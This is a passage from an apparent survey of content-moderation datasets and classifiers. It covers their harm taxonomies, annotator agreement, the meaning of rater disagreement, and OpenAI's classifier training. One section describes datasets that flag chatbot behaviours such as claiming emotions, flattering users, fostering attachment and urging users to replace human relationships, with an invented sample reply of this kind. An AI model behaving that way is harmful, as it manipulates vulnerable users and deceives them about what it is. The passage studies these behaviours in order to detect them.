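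For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues tried to derive separate labels for prompts and replies from annotators' verdicts on whole dialogues. The majority verdict became the prompt's label. If that verdict was safe, the reply was also labeled safe. If it was unsafe, three language models voted on whether the reply was harmful, so that a refusal could be labeled safe.

This procedure fixes the labels for refusals but can mislabel prompts. In the Llama Guard paper's tiger example, an annotator would have to mark the dialogue unsafe because the chatbot suggested theft, and the user's harmless question would then get an unsafe label too.

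The human labels may not cover the whole dataset. Ghosh and colleagues report 86,736 annotations, with at least three per sample. That is enough for at most about 28,900 of the 34,248 samples, so the 5,200 synthetic refusals probably had no human labels of their own.

### OpenAI's graded taxonomy

Markov and colleagues divided OpenAI's three largest categories into numbered grades. A higher number means a more serious violation, and zero means the content is close to a violation but allowed.

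| Category | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | S3: involves minors; S2: shows acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or contextual content, such as sex education |
| Hate | H2: threatens a group or calls for violence against it; H1: derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group's identity; H0.b: contextualized hate speech, such as a quotation in a commentary |
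| Violence | V2: extremely graphic violence; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depiction of violence in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description of self-harm or support for it | None listed |
| Harassment | Content that may torment or annoy people in real life, or make harassment more likely | None listed |

The grades separate calls to kill the members of a group from claims that they are dishonest, which are both hateful but could have very different consequences. Markov and colleagues also report that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between annotators. The allowed grades matter as much as the forbidden ones because annotators use them to decide how to label a slur in a news report or a battle in a history lesson, but there is no such guidance for self-harm and harassment.

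The grades measure different things in different categories. For sexual content, the line between S1 and S2 depends on what is legal, mostly in the United States. For violence, the line between V1 and V2 depends partly on how graphic the text is, so a gory story could receive a higher grade than a real threat. OpenAI's classifier predicted the five categories but only the most serious grade of sexual content, hate and violence, so a developer could not use it to separate S1 from S2.

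HaloGuard applies the idea of allowed neighbors on a much larger scale. Its policy lists the legitimate uses most easily confused with each harmful subcategory. For arson, these include fire investigation and fire-science education, which share words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point" with instructions for setting a fire.

### Llama Guard's rule about self-harm

Inan and colleagues defined most of Llama Guard's six categories by what a statement might lead someone to do. Text about violence, weapons, drugs or crime is a violation if it encourages people to cause harm or could help them do it, but not if it merely describes a crime. The main exceptions are explicit sexual content and hateful statements, which are violations in themselves.

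The rule about self-harm forbids statements that encourage, condone or enable self-harm, much like the rules for other categories. It also requires a link to health resources whenever a user expresses or implies an intent to self-harm.

Almost all the other rules in these taxonomies concern what a text contains, but a reply breaks this one by omitting a link. Annotators can check for a link more easily than they can judge whether a reply is kind or wise. But a careful reply fails if it has no link, even though a cold reply with one can pass. The rule also doesn't settle some cases, such as a reply that gives a crisis line's telephone number but no link.

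A classifier trained on this dataset would have had few examples from which to learn the rule. Only 96 of the 13,997 replies have a self-harm label, and the team set aside a quarter of the data for testing, which leaves about 72 for training. Some of those probably broke the rule by encouraging self-harm rather than by lacking a link.

### Two labels, many categories or a middle ground

Most of these datasets give each text a final label of "safe" or "unsafe". Many also record categories of violation, and one text can belong to several. In BeaverTails, for example, hate speech often appears together with discrimination.

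Inan and colleagues turn category scores into a binary verdict by taking the highest score in any category. If a classifier gives a message 0.2 for hate and 0.9 for violence, its overall score is 0.9. This makes classifiers with different taxonomies easier to compare, but it hides some mistakes. A classifier that flags a drug recipe as sexual content counts as correct, because both the gold label and the verdict are "unsafe". A company that wants to tell users why it blocked a message also needs the right category.

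A binary label also forces a decision on borderline cases. In Aegis, annotators could choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous text, which a cautious service could block and a permissive one could allow. Ghosh and colleagues' 2024 test set has 1,199 samples, of which 639 are labeled unsafe and 148 are labeled as needing caution. Violations make up 53 percent of the set if the ambiguous samples are allowed and 66 percent if they are blocked.

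Qwen3Guard has a similar middle label, "controversial", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on which applications' rules may differ. To assign this label, the team divided training data already labeled safe or unsafe into two halves. On each half, they trained two models, changing the proportion of safe and unsafe examples so that one tended to flag borderline text and the other tended to accept it. Each pair of models then classified the other half of the data, and the team labeled text controversial where the two disagreed.

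The report contradicts itself about this step. It first says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the model with extra safe examples as the stricter one. Either way, the procedure finds text near the boundary the models have learned between safe and unsafe. People might agree about some of that text and disagree about quite different texts.

Users of Qwen3Guard can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, the largest version had an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, it had an F1 of 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The model was the same in both modes, so the opposite results come from how the datasets were labeled. Much of the borderline text that counts as unsafe in Aegis counts as acceptable in ToxicChat.

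### Three messages under four definitions

Suppose a chatbot receives these invented messages in separate conversations:

- Insult: "You useless heap of scrap, my toaster gives better answers than you do."
- Disclosure: "I started hurting myself again last week, and I don't think I can stop."
- Scene: "Write the chapter of my novel where Marta kills the guard with a bayonet, and make it bloody."

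The table applies four definitions to the user's message alone. "Judgment" marks a verdict that the published rules don't settle.

| Definition | Insult | Disclosure | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's taxonomy (2023) | Acceptable | Acceptable (judgment) | Acceptable (judgment) |
| Llama Guard (2023) | Acceptable | Acceptable (judgment) | Acceptable (judgment) |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Violation (severity is a judgment) | Controversial (judgment) | Controversial (judgment) |
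| HaloGuard (2026) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable (judgment) |

Only Qwen3Guard's policy clearly covers the insult. It lists insults and offensive language under "Unethical Acts" and doesn't require a human target. OpenAI's 2023 taxonomy and Llama Guard's don't cover the insult.

HaloGuard deliberately excludes insults like this. Its classifier looks for requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise forbidden help, and someone who merely swears at a chatbot isn't asking for any. Its developers plan to cover abusive speech in a later release. The exclusion is reasonable for a filter meant to stop harmful answers, but it affects results on other datasets. ToxicChat's labels follow a definition of offensive language, so accepting a rude message there may count as a miss even though HaloGuard followed its own policy.

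The disclosure neither encourages self-harm nor describes it graphically, so it seems acceptable under OpenAI's and Llama Guard's rules. HaloGuard's policy explicitly treats messages from people seeking support as harmless. Qwen3Guard's self-harm category covers encouragement and methods, which the message lacks, but its general principles call for detecting user messages that raise potentially harmful topics. The most natural reading of Qwen3Guard's rules is that the message is "Controversial".

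Whether a user's request for a bayonet fight in a novel counts as a violation depends on how a policy treats fiction. Qwen3Guard's "Violent" category includes depictions of violence and makes no exception for novels, though the harm arguably depends on context. Llama Guard's category requires encouragement or practical help, and the scene offers little of either. HaloGuard's policy lists creative writing among its harmless topics, and the user is asking for prose rather than instructions.

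The definitions differ more once the chatbot answers. If it writes an extremely graphic chapter, the chapter could be a V2 violation under OpenAI's taxonomy but still be acceptable under Llama Guard's. If it answers the disclosure with sympathy and suggests calling a friend, the reply breaks Llama Guard's rule because it doesn't include a link. The same reply doesn't break OpenAI's or Qwen3Guard's rules, and HaloGuard doesn't evaluate replies.

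### The chatbot's own conduct

Under most of these policies, a chatbot's reply is dangerous because of the information or encouragement it contains. Two datasets from 2026 instead concern the relationship a chatbot builds with its user.

Akpinar and colleagues argue that nobody can label psychological harm from a single reply. The harm depends on the user and may develop over many conversations. They therefore label eight kinds of behavior that could contribute to it:

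- **Claiming consciousness:** the chatbot says or implies that it is self-aware, has subjective experiences or wants to continue existing.
- **Claiming human experience:** it presents a childhood, family, hobbies or other personal history as its own.
- **Claiming physical embodiment:** it claims a body, a physical location or direct sensory perception.
- **Claiming emotions:** it claims genuine feelings, moods or personal desires.
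- **Attachment reinforcement:** it presents the user's continued attention as meeting its own emotional needs.
- **Human-replacement encouragement:** it presents itself as better than human relationships or as a substitute for them.
- **Unconditional-agreement promise:** it promises to support the user's beliefs or decisions whatever the evidence or consequences.
- **Privacy-violation encouragement:** it helps the user monitor or expose another person without permission.

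The definitions make exceptions for a chatbot that discusses theories of consciousness, says "I'm happy to help" or reports that it searched the web. A single positive label signals risk but is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

To create the dataset, the team had synthetic users try to provoke these behaviors in current chatbots. Language models then judged every reply three times for each behavior, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7 percent of the labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4 percent of them. The team chose this sample to have a higher share of positives than the full dataset, so the figure doesn't give the overall error rate.

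In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from rules about how a chatbot should behave. Their Social AI Design Code, written with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff, has three principles: a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and avoid prolonging conversations for their own sake. The code forbids flattery, deference to mistaken beliefs, made-up personal details and tactics that keep users talking. It also forbids "we" when the word implies that the chatbot is human. An informed adult can override these defaults, for example by asking for role-play.

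The benchmark has 969 opening messages, 322 taken from WildChat and 647 rewritten from its conversations. Each message has a list of the rules that replies to it are likely to break, for a total of 3,147 checks. One rule requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to treat it as a person. Replies from 26 chatbots failed 63 percent of the checks on this rule. The team selected messages that had provoked violations in older models, so this rate would not apply to ordinary traffic. A reply breaks the disclosure rule by leaving something out, as with Llama Guard's rule about health links.

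The two sets of definitions partly overlap. Suppose a chatbot answers the disclosure of self-harm with "I feel so sad reading this. You don't need anyone else tonight, because you have me." Under Akpinar and colleagues' definitions, the reply claims to have emotions and encourages the user to replace human relationships. It also breaks the rules on emotional expression and relationships in Huang and colleagues' design code. A milder answer, such as "I can help you feel better tonight", would probably be acceptable under Akpinar and colleagues' definitions, but the design code forbids a chatbot from presenting itself as able to comfort a user in distress.

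## How far do annotators agree, and what does disagreement mean?

Two annotators can apply the same definition to the same message and still disagree. If two of three annotators call a reply harmful, most datasets record it only as harmful, so anyone who later scores a classifier on that reply can't see that the third annotator disagreed. Dataset builders usually report how often their annotators agreed, but the figures are hard to compare. Some researchers treat disagreement as error that clearer rules should remove, while others think it reflects real differences between people and want datasets to keep it.

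### Agreement beyond chance

ToxicChat's four annotators reached 96.11 percent agreement in their trial on 720 messages. Only 7.22 percent of the messages were toxic, however, so the annotators could have agreed most of the time without reading anything, by calling nearly every message harmless. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

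A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose each ToxicChat annotator marked 7.22 percent of messages as toxic. If two annotators assigned labels at random at that rate, both would choose "toxic" for 0.0722 × 0.0722, or 0.5 percent, of messages and "non-toxic" for 0.9278 × 0.9278, or 86.1 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 86.6 percent. With observed agreement of 96.1 percent, kappa is (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), or about 0.71.

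This is only an estimate, because Lin and colleagues do not explain how they computed the 96.11 percent. The estimate assumes it is the average agreement between pairs of annotators. But 96.11 percent is also 692 of the 720 messages, so it could be the share on which all four annotators agreed. Pairs would then have agreed on 97 to 98 percent of messages, and kappa would be between 0.81 and 0.85. Individual annotators may also have flagged more than 7.22 percent of messages, since a message needed three votes to count as toxic. That would lower chance agreement and raise kappa.

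When half of the items are violations, chance agreement is only 50 percent, so annotators who agree on 77.5 percent of items have a kappa of 0.55. Much of the gap between 96 and 77.5 percent comes from how rare toxic messages are in ToxicChat.

The share of violations in a dataset also distorts kappa. Two annotators who each judge 95 percent of violations and 95 percent of acceptable items correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, would agree on 90.5 percent of items in any dataset. Their kappa would be 0.81 if half of the items were violations, but only 0.53 at ToxicChat's toxicity rate. A low kappa on live traffic may therefore be due as much to the rarity of violations as to annotator error.

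### Agreement across the datasets

Rao and colleagues had three annotators answer three questions about each exchange in WildGuardTest, the human-labeled test set in WildGuardMix. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which can be used with more than two annotators. Kappa was 0.72 for whether the reply was a refusal, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the reply was harmful.

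The instructions may explain some of the difference. They describe several kinds of refusal and compliance in detail. For example, a reply that refuses at first and then answers anyway counts as compliance. The definition of harm, by contrast, ends with a catch-all for anything else that is harmful "by common sense". Refusals may also be easier to recognize.

Ji and colleagues report that BeaverTails annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label 81.68 percent of the time. Since 55 percent of the labels are "unsafe", chance agreement is about 51 percent and kappa is about 0.63. The annotators agreed only 60.91 percent of the time when they ranked replies to the same question by harmlessness, which is a kappa of about 0.22 if each comparison had two possible outcomes. They had to rank every safe reply above every unsafe one, so most of this disagreement was probably about replies with the same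 label. Annotators apparently find it much harder to agree on which of two unsafe replies is worse than on whether a reply is unsafe.

Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of about 74 percent for Aegis 2.0. It is unclear whether annotators had to match only on safe or unsafe, or on one of two dozen labels. If they chose between safe and unsafe and the split was even, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would be 0.48. With two dozen labels, 74 percent would be a much better result, because two people would rarely pick the same label by chance.

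Agreement varies just as widely among recent datasets. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated chatbots' replies on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 for text prompts and 0.79 for prompts with images. Alpha is related to kappa and can count ratings that are close on a scale as partial agreement. The team gave stock refusals their own level, below "not at all harmful". If those refusals were included in the calculation, they would have raised alpha, because they are easy to agree on.

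*DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, found far less agreement. Two annotators judged each of 525 replies as harmful or safe and disagreed on 143. Kappa averaged 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and lowest for replies that express pity, where kappa was 0.09.

The highest agreement figures come from reviews of existing labels. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two reviewers examined 128 items from GuardSet, a dataset for guard models, along with each item's label and an explanation for it. One accepted all 128 labels and the other accepted 127. This does not show that independent annotators would agree, because a person who reads a plausible label and a reason for it may accept a verdict they would not have reached alone.

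| Dataset | Annotators per item | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (2023) | 3.34 on average | Exchange safe or unsafe | 81.7% | About 0.63 (estimate) |
| ToxicChat trial (2023) | 4 | Message toxic or not | 96.1% | About 0.71 (estimate) |
| WildGuardTest (2024) | 3 | Prompt harmful | – | 0.55 |
| WildGuardTest (2024) | 3 | Reply a refusal | – | 0.72 |
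| WildGuardTest (2024) | 3 | Reply harmful | – | 0.50 |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | At least 3 | Unclear | About 74% | – |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Up to 17 | Reply's harm, five-point scale | – | About 0.80 (alpha) |
| *DisaBench* | 2 | Reply harmful or safe | 72.8% | 0.31 |

The choice of annotators affects these figures too. ToxicChat's four annotators all worked on one research team. Rao and colleagues recruited theirs online, but admitted only people who matched the researchers' answers on at least 80 percent of a screening task. Selecting annotators in these ways makes labels more consistent, partly because it leaves out people who would have read the rules differently.

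### GPT-4 as an annotator

Rao and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels for WildGuardMix's training data against human labels on a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 92 percent of items for prompt harm, 95 percent for refusals and 82 percent for response harm.

Whether those figures are good depends on how often another person would have matched the vote. We can estimate this roughly from the WildGuardTest kappas if we assume that every item has a correct answer, that the two answers are equally common, and that annotators are equally skilled and make mistakes independently. A kappa of 0.55 then means that each annotator is right 87 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 95 percent of the time, and a fourth annotator would match that majority on 84 percent of items.

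| Question | Kappa among annotators | Expected match between another person and the vote | GPT-4's match with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harmful | 0.55 | 84% | 92% |
| Reply a refusal | 0.72 | 91% | 95% |
| Reply harmful | 0.50 | 81% | 82% |

On these assumptions, GPT-4 did about as well as another annotator on response harm and better on the other two questions. The comparison is rough because the kappas come from the test set, while GPT-4's figures come from the training data, which may have been easier to label. Although GPT-4 did about as well as a person on response harm, it still disagreed with the annotators' vote on nearly one in five replies in the data used to train WildGuard to recognize harmful replies.

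GPT-4 also influenced the test labels. After the vote, the team ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items where it disagreed with the human label. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it misses those that GPT-4 also made. The corrections therefore tend to move the labels toward GPT-4's judgments, which gives GPT-4 and any classifier trained on its labels an advantage on this test.

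### How OpenAI looks for bad labels

Markov and colleagues argue that vague instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgment, which produces inconsistent labels that are harder for the classifier to learn from. OpenAI therefore held regular calibration sessions to review borderline items and cases where outside annotators and the company's own auditors disagreed. The team then added examples and more precise definitions to the instructions.

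Auditors also rechecked the annotators' work. Because violations are rare, they chose 20 items in each category instead of sampling at random: 10 that annotators had labeled as violations, to check for false alarms, and 10 that the current classifier scored above 50 percent, to check for missed violations. The team then computed F1 for each category, treating the auditors' labels as correct, which showed where annotators needed retraining. The sample excluded violations that both the annotator and the classifier missed, so these scores probably overstated the annotators' accuracy.

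The team also used the classifier to check its own training data for suspect labels. They split the data into two parts, trained a model on each, and used each model to score the part it was not trained on. They flagged items where the model's prediction differed from the existing label. Auditors examined a random portion of the flagged items, and if more than 30 percent of those were mislabeled, annotators relabeled all the flagged items.

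Training a model on each half of the data and comparing its predictions with the labels in the other half can catch isolated mistakes. One careless label among thousands hardly changes what a model learns, so the model trained on the other half can predict a different label. If annotators make the same mistake consistently, it will appear in both halves and both models will learn it.

Qwen3Guard's developers split their data in a similar way, but they used conflicting verdicts to find "controversial" text. A conflict can mean that the label is wrong or that the case is hard, and someone has to read the item to find out which.

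Ghosh and colleagues describe similar supervision for Aegis 2.0. Project leads rechecked at least 15 percent of the items they reviewed for three-way agreement and sent corrections to the annotators. Annotators had group training every two weeks and at least one full workday between batches to correct their own labels. But their written instructions include considering whether a text makes them uncomfortable, which is the kind of personal reaction that OpenAI tried to keep out of its labels.

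### A hundred opinions on each conversation

*DICES Dataset*, by contrast, collects as many personal reactions as possible. DICES-350, the version its Google-led team describes most fully, contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each of the 123 raters, recruited in the United States, judged the last reply in every conversation.

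The team planned to have equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. Of the 104 who remained, 21 were Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 25 White and 13 multiracial. The age groups were less balanced, with nearly half of the raters in Generation Z.

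For each reply, raters answered 16 questions covering the five DICES criteria. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question, "unsure" if they answered "unsure" at least once but never "yes", and "safe" otherwise. Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60 percent were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

An in-house trust and safety expert also labeled each conversation, and five other experts verified the label. These experts write the guidelines for raters. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30 percent of all conversations, and only the crowd did in 4 percent. If the expert labels were about evenly split between safe and unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, kappa between expert and crowd was only about 0.32.

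In nearly nine out of ten of these cases, the expert was stricter than the crowd. Careless mistakes would have gone in both directions, so the expert and the crowd were evidently using different standards, even though one "yes" in 16 answers was enough for a rater to count a conversation as unsafe. Majority voting probably contributed too. If 40 percent of raters object to a reply, the verdict is still "safe", but an expert whose job is to anticipate complaints might reasonably call it unsafe.

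### Do groups of raters differ?

In one of the conversations, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 considered this unsafe, 35 considered it safe and the rest were unsure. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 percent of Black raters found it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters, and suggests that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

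To look for a pattern beyond a single example, the team analyzed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. They used a Bayesian multilevel model, which predicts a rating from the rater's demographic groups while giving each rater and each conversation its own baseline. This keeps one unusually strict rater, or one conversation that offends everybody, from being mistaken for a difference between groups. The model also gives a range of plausible values for each estimate, which matters when a group is small.

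Some combinations of ethnicity and gender had a clear effect, though neither did alone. East Asian women were about 54 percent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. Responses to severity also differed by ethnicity. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20 percent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 percent for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters.

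However, only ten of the raters were Indigenous. The team also estimates that Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were about three times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the plausible range is 0.8 to 15.7 times. Adding combinations of demographic traits barely improved the model's predictions. The findings on age are unusable because the paper contradicts itself. Its results section associates greater age with fewer "safe" ratings, but its discussion describes younger raters as more likely to choose "unsafe".

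The team may also have removed some of the disagreement it wanted to study. It flagged raters as possibly unreliable partly for disagreeing with others unusually often. Staff then checked those raters' answers by hand, and the team excluded 31 people in all. Some may have been careless, but a sincere rater with rare opinions could look much the same.

A more recent study, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), found that demographic traits explain little of the variation in ratings. In it, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts, selected to include many borderline cases, from 0 for harmless to 100 for extremely harmful, according to their own values. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27 percent of the variation. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2 percent, or 7 percent when the model included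 combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These differences are real on average, but a person's background would be little help in predicting how they would rate a given message.

Some disagreement comes from raters contradicting themselves. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports two rounds of ratings, four months apart, of the 990 conversations in the other version of DICES. Nineteen raters took part in both rounds, and 11 of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. Ten changes is very few, because each conversation had 25 questions and raters typically judged hundreds of conversations. But one rater changed 3,199 answers, which is hard to explain as a considered change of view.

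### Error, ambiguity or values?

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement by its cause. Sometimes annotators misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's message when they were asked to judge the reply. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote a slur. And sometimes annotators understand the policy but disagree about what is harmful. Better training can fix misunderstandings and better wording can fix ambiguity, but neither will resolve differences in values.

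OpenAI's quality control addresses misunderstanding and ambiguity. This makes sense for a company enforcing its own policy, because users can reasonably expect the same message to get the same verdict whoever reads it. If the policy permits battle scenes, an annotator who flags one because it is upsetting has made a mistake, even if the reaction is sincere. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' social and cultural backgrounds affect their decisions, but they respond by giving annotators less discretion.

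Oesterling and colleagues object that clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Their example is the principle that a chatbot should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A company could define those words precisely enough for all annotators to agree, but whoever wrote the definition would have settled the disagreement themselves. High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but the people affected by the rule may still reject it.

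What disagreement means depends on what the annotators were asked to do. If two annotators disagree about whether a reply contains the health link that Llama Guard's policy requires, one of them is wrong. Li and colleagues asked people to apply their own values, so a rater can give an unusual answer and still be following the instructions. WildGuardTest falls between these cases because its annotators had a list of harms but could also use common sense. Its kappa of 0.50 for response harm could result from careless reading, an unclear definition or different values, and readers can't tell which from the kappa alone.

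Asking annotators for their reasons would help, but it takes time, and people often explain their decisions inaccurately. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer each annotator's personal policy from the labels. They compiled 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and used a language model's numerical representations of text to identify the concepts in each text, about ten on average. For each annotator, they then fitted a small model that predicts an "unsafe" label from those concepts. Concepts can only count toward "unsafe", so the model predicts "safe" by default.

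Comparing two of these models could show, for instance, that one annotator flags almost any mention of drugs while another does so only when weapons also appear. In tests with language models as the annotators, the small models predicted more than 80 percent of labels correctly. But they show only where two annotators differ, not why, because a person who flags every mention of drugs would produce the same labels whether they misread the policy or disagreed with it. The concepts also record what a text mentions but not its purpose, which often determines whether it violates the policy.

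### Scoring classifiers against a range of opinions

Researchers can use a dataset that keeps every rating to test whether a classifier predicts the range of opinion as well as the majority view. Li and colleagues did this with WildGuard and several general-purpose language models. They put human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between a model's prediction and a person's rating.

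| Model and method | Average error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, safe or unsafe verdict | 0.403 |
| Random scores | 0.386 |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.364 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, examples with average ratings | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1, examples with one person's ratings | 0.196 |

WildGuard's verdicts were further from people's ratings than random scores were. A verdict can only be 0 or 1, so it is off by about half the scale when the rating is in the middle. Using WildGuard's probability instead reduced the error, which suggests that a classifier's score contains some information about borderline cases that its verdict doesn't. These results don't show that WildGuard enforces its policy badly, because its developers trained it to sort prompts into harmful and harmless, and Li and colleagues chose prompts that people find hard to sort.

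The last two rows give more direct evidence on whether disagreement is noise. GPT-4.1 was given 100 example prompts with ratings and predicted ratings for 50 others. Its predictions of a person's ratings were much better when the examples showed that person's own ratings instead of the group's average. If people had disagreed only because of random slips, their own ratings would not have improved the predictions. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since someone who rates everything 20 points higher than others is easy to predict. Even so, much of the disagreement is consistent across prompts, although raters' backgrounds explain little of it.

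A similar approach can work in training. *DICES Dataset* cites earlier research on hate speech in which a network performed better when it learned to predict each rater separately while sharing most of what it learned between them. A moderation service still has to decide whether to block a message, but it could base that decision on the predicted share of people who would object, such as 40 percent, which a model can't learn from majority labels.

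### What a majority vote discards

Majority voting removes real mistakes. In the calculation for WildGuardTest, annotators who were each right 87 percent of the time produced a majority that was right 95 percent of the time. The calculation assumed that every item has a correct answer and that annotators err independently. When groups hold different views, the majority label depends on who is on the panel.

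The lynching-tree conversation shows how much a label can depend on who rates the reply. If a dataset builder drew three of the 104 raters at random, the majority would call the reply unsafe about 63 percent of the time. That figure would be about 30 percent with three White raters and nearly 80 percent with three Black raters. Each panel would produce a single label, and someone using the dataset could not tell that another panel might have reversed it.

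Such cases are common, at least in conversations meant to provoke a chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues had 40 ratings for each of their 990 conversations, and about a quarter of these had between 15 and 25 votes on each side. If opinion on a conversation is evenly divided, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, and a dataset with three annotators per item would then record complete agreement.

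Dataset builders also discard uncertainty. Rao and colleagues let annotators answer "unsure" and removed items on which no two annotators gave the same answer. In their Aegis 2.0 experiments, Ghosh and colleagues counted "Needs Caution" as safe, so they trained the classifier to accept text that annotators had deliberately not labeled safe.

Removing disputed items can make a dataset look cleaner, but those items are not a random sample. In *DisaBench*, the annotators agreed on 382 replies and considered 17.5 percent of them harmful. A fifth rater then judged the 143 disputed replies and found 57 (40 percent) harmful. Dropping the disputed replies would have removed nearly half of the harmful ones.

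## How are moderation classifiers trained?

To train a moderation classifier, developers usually start with a model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. They show it labeled examples and adjust it to bring its predictions closer to the labels. This process is routine, but choosing the examples is harder because violations are rare in live traffic and many harmless messages contain the same words as harmful ones.

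### Searching live traffic for rare violations

OpenAI first described its method in 2022. Classifiers trained on public datasets had done poorly on the company's own traffic, so Markov and colleagues needed labeled examples from that traffic. But only 0.017 percent of sampled user prompts contained threatening hate, so annotators would have to read about 6,000 random prompts to find one example.

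The classifier is a small GPT model. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next word with eight small networks, one for each category the classifier scores. The paper calls the model an encoder in one section and a decoder in another. An encoder relates every word of a text to every other word, while a decoder processes text from left to right and can generate it. GPT models are decoders, so OpenAI probably used a decoder.

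The team improved the classifier in rounds. In each round, they drew a large random sample of production messages, masked personal details and scored every message with the latest version of the classifier. They then sent annotators some messages chosen at random, to keep part of the training data representative of the traffic, some with high scores, which were likely violations, and some with scores near 0.5. The classifier is least reliable on messages with scores near 0.5, so labeling one of them improves it more than labeling another obvious insult.

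Finally, the team combined the streams and weighted each group of similar messages by the square root of its size to limit the influence of large groups. A group with 100 times as many messages as another got only 10 times the weight.

To test the method, the team started with 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 production messages and added about 2,000 of them, with labels, to the training data. They repeated the experiment with purely random selection. The table shows how many of the selected messages were violations.

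| Category | Random selection | Three streams | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 3.4% | About 40% | 12 times |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |

At these rates, three rounds yield about 40 examples of threatening hate instead of two. The classifier trained on the three streams also improved more in every category.

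Two of the streams depend on what the classifier already detects. If it scores polite requests for help with shoplifting near zero, annotators can find them only in the random stream, and no faster than by reading conversations at random.

### Correcting shortcuts with synthetic examples

A classifier trained on few examples of a violation can learn to associate incidental words or symbols with it. An early version of OpenAI's classifier flagged the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hateful, after training on 21 examples that contained it, 17 of them hateful. The classifier also gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

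Markov and colleagues responded with sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was hateful if the subject was a group of people and harmless if it was an object, such as a black blanket. The classifier therefore couldn't predict the label from the insult or the word "black" alone and had to consider how they combined.

The team started with about 90,000 public examples, added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and then added 60,000 labeled production messages. The table shows the AUPRC on production traffic after each step, averaged over three training runs.

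| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With production messages too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples clearly helped with hate, which the templates targeted. They barely helped with self-harm and made the classifier worse at recognizing graphic violence. Production messages helped far more in every category shown, but the test messages also came from production, which favors training data from the same source.

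Without production labels, the team could get part of this benefit from unlabeled production messages. During training, an extra network estimated the difference between public and production text, and the classifier learned to represent the two similarly. When all the labeled training data was public, this raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. When the training set also included labeled production messages, the gain for self-harm was only about 0.01, and the score for hate fell slightly.

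OpenAI also used GPT-3 to write examples for categories such as self-harm, for which public datasets were hard to find. These examples were useful at the start for training the first classifier and its annotators. Later, the team generated twice as many examples as its labeled training set contained and assumed that each had the label specified in its prompt, but adding them made the classifier worse.

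### Putting the policy in the prompt

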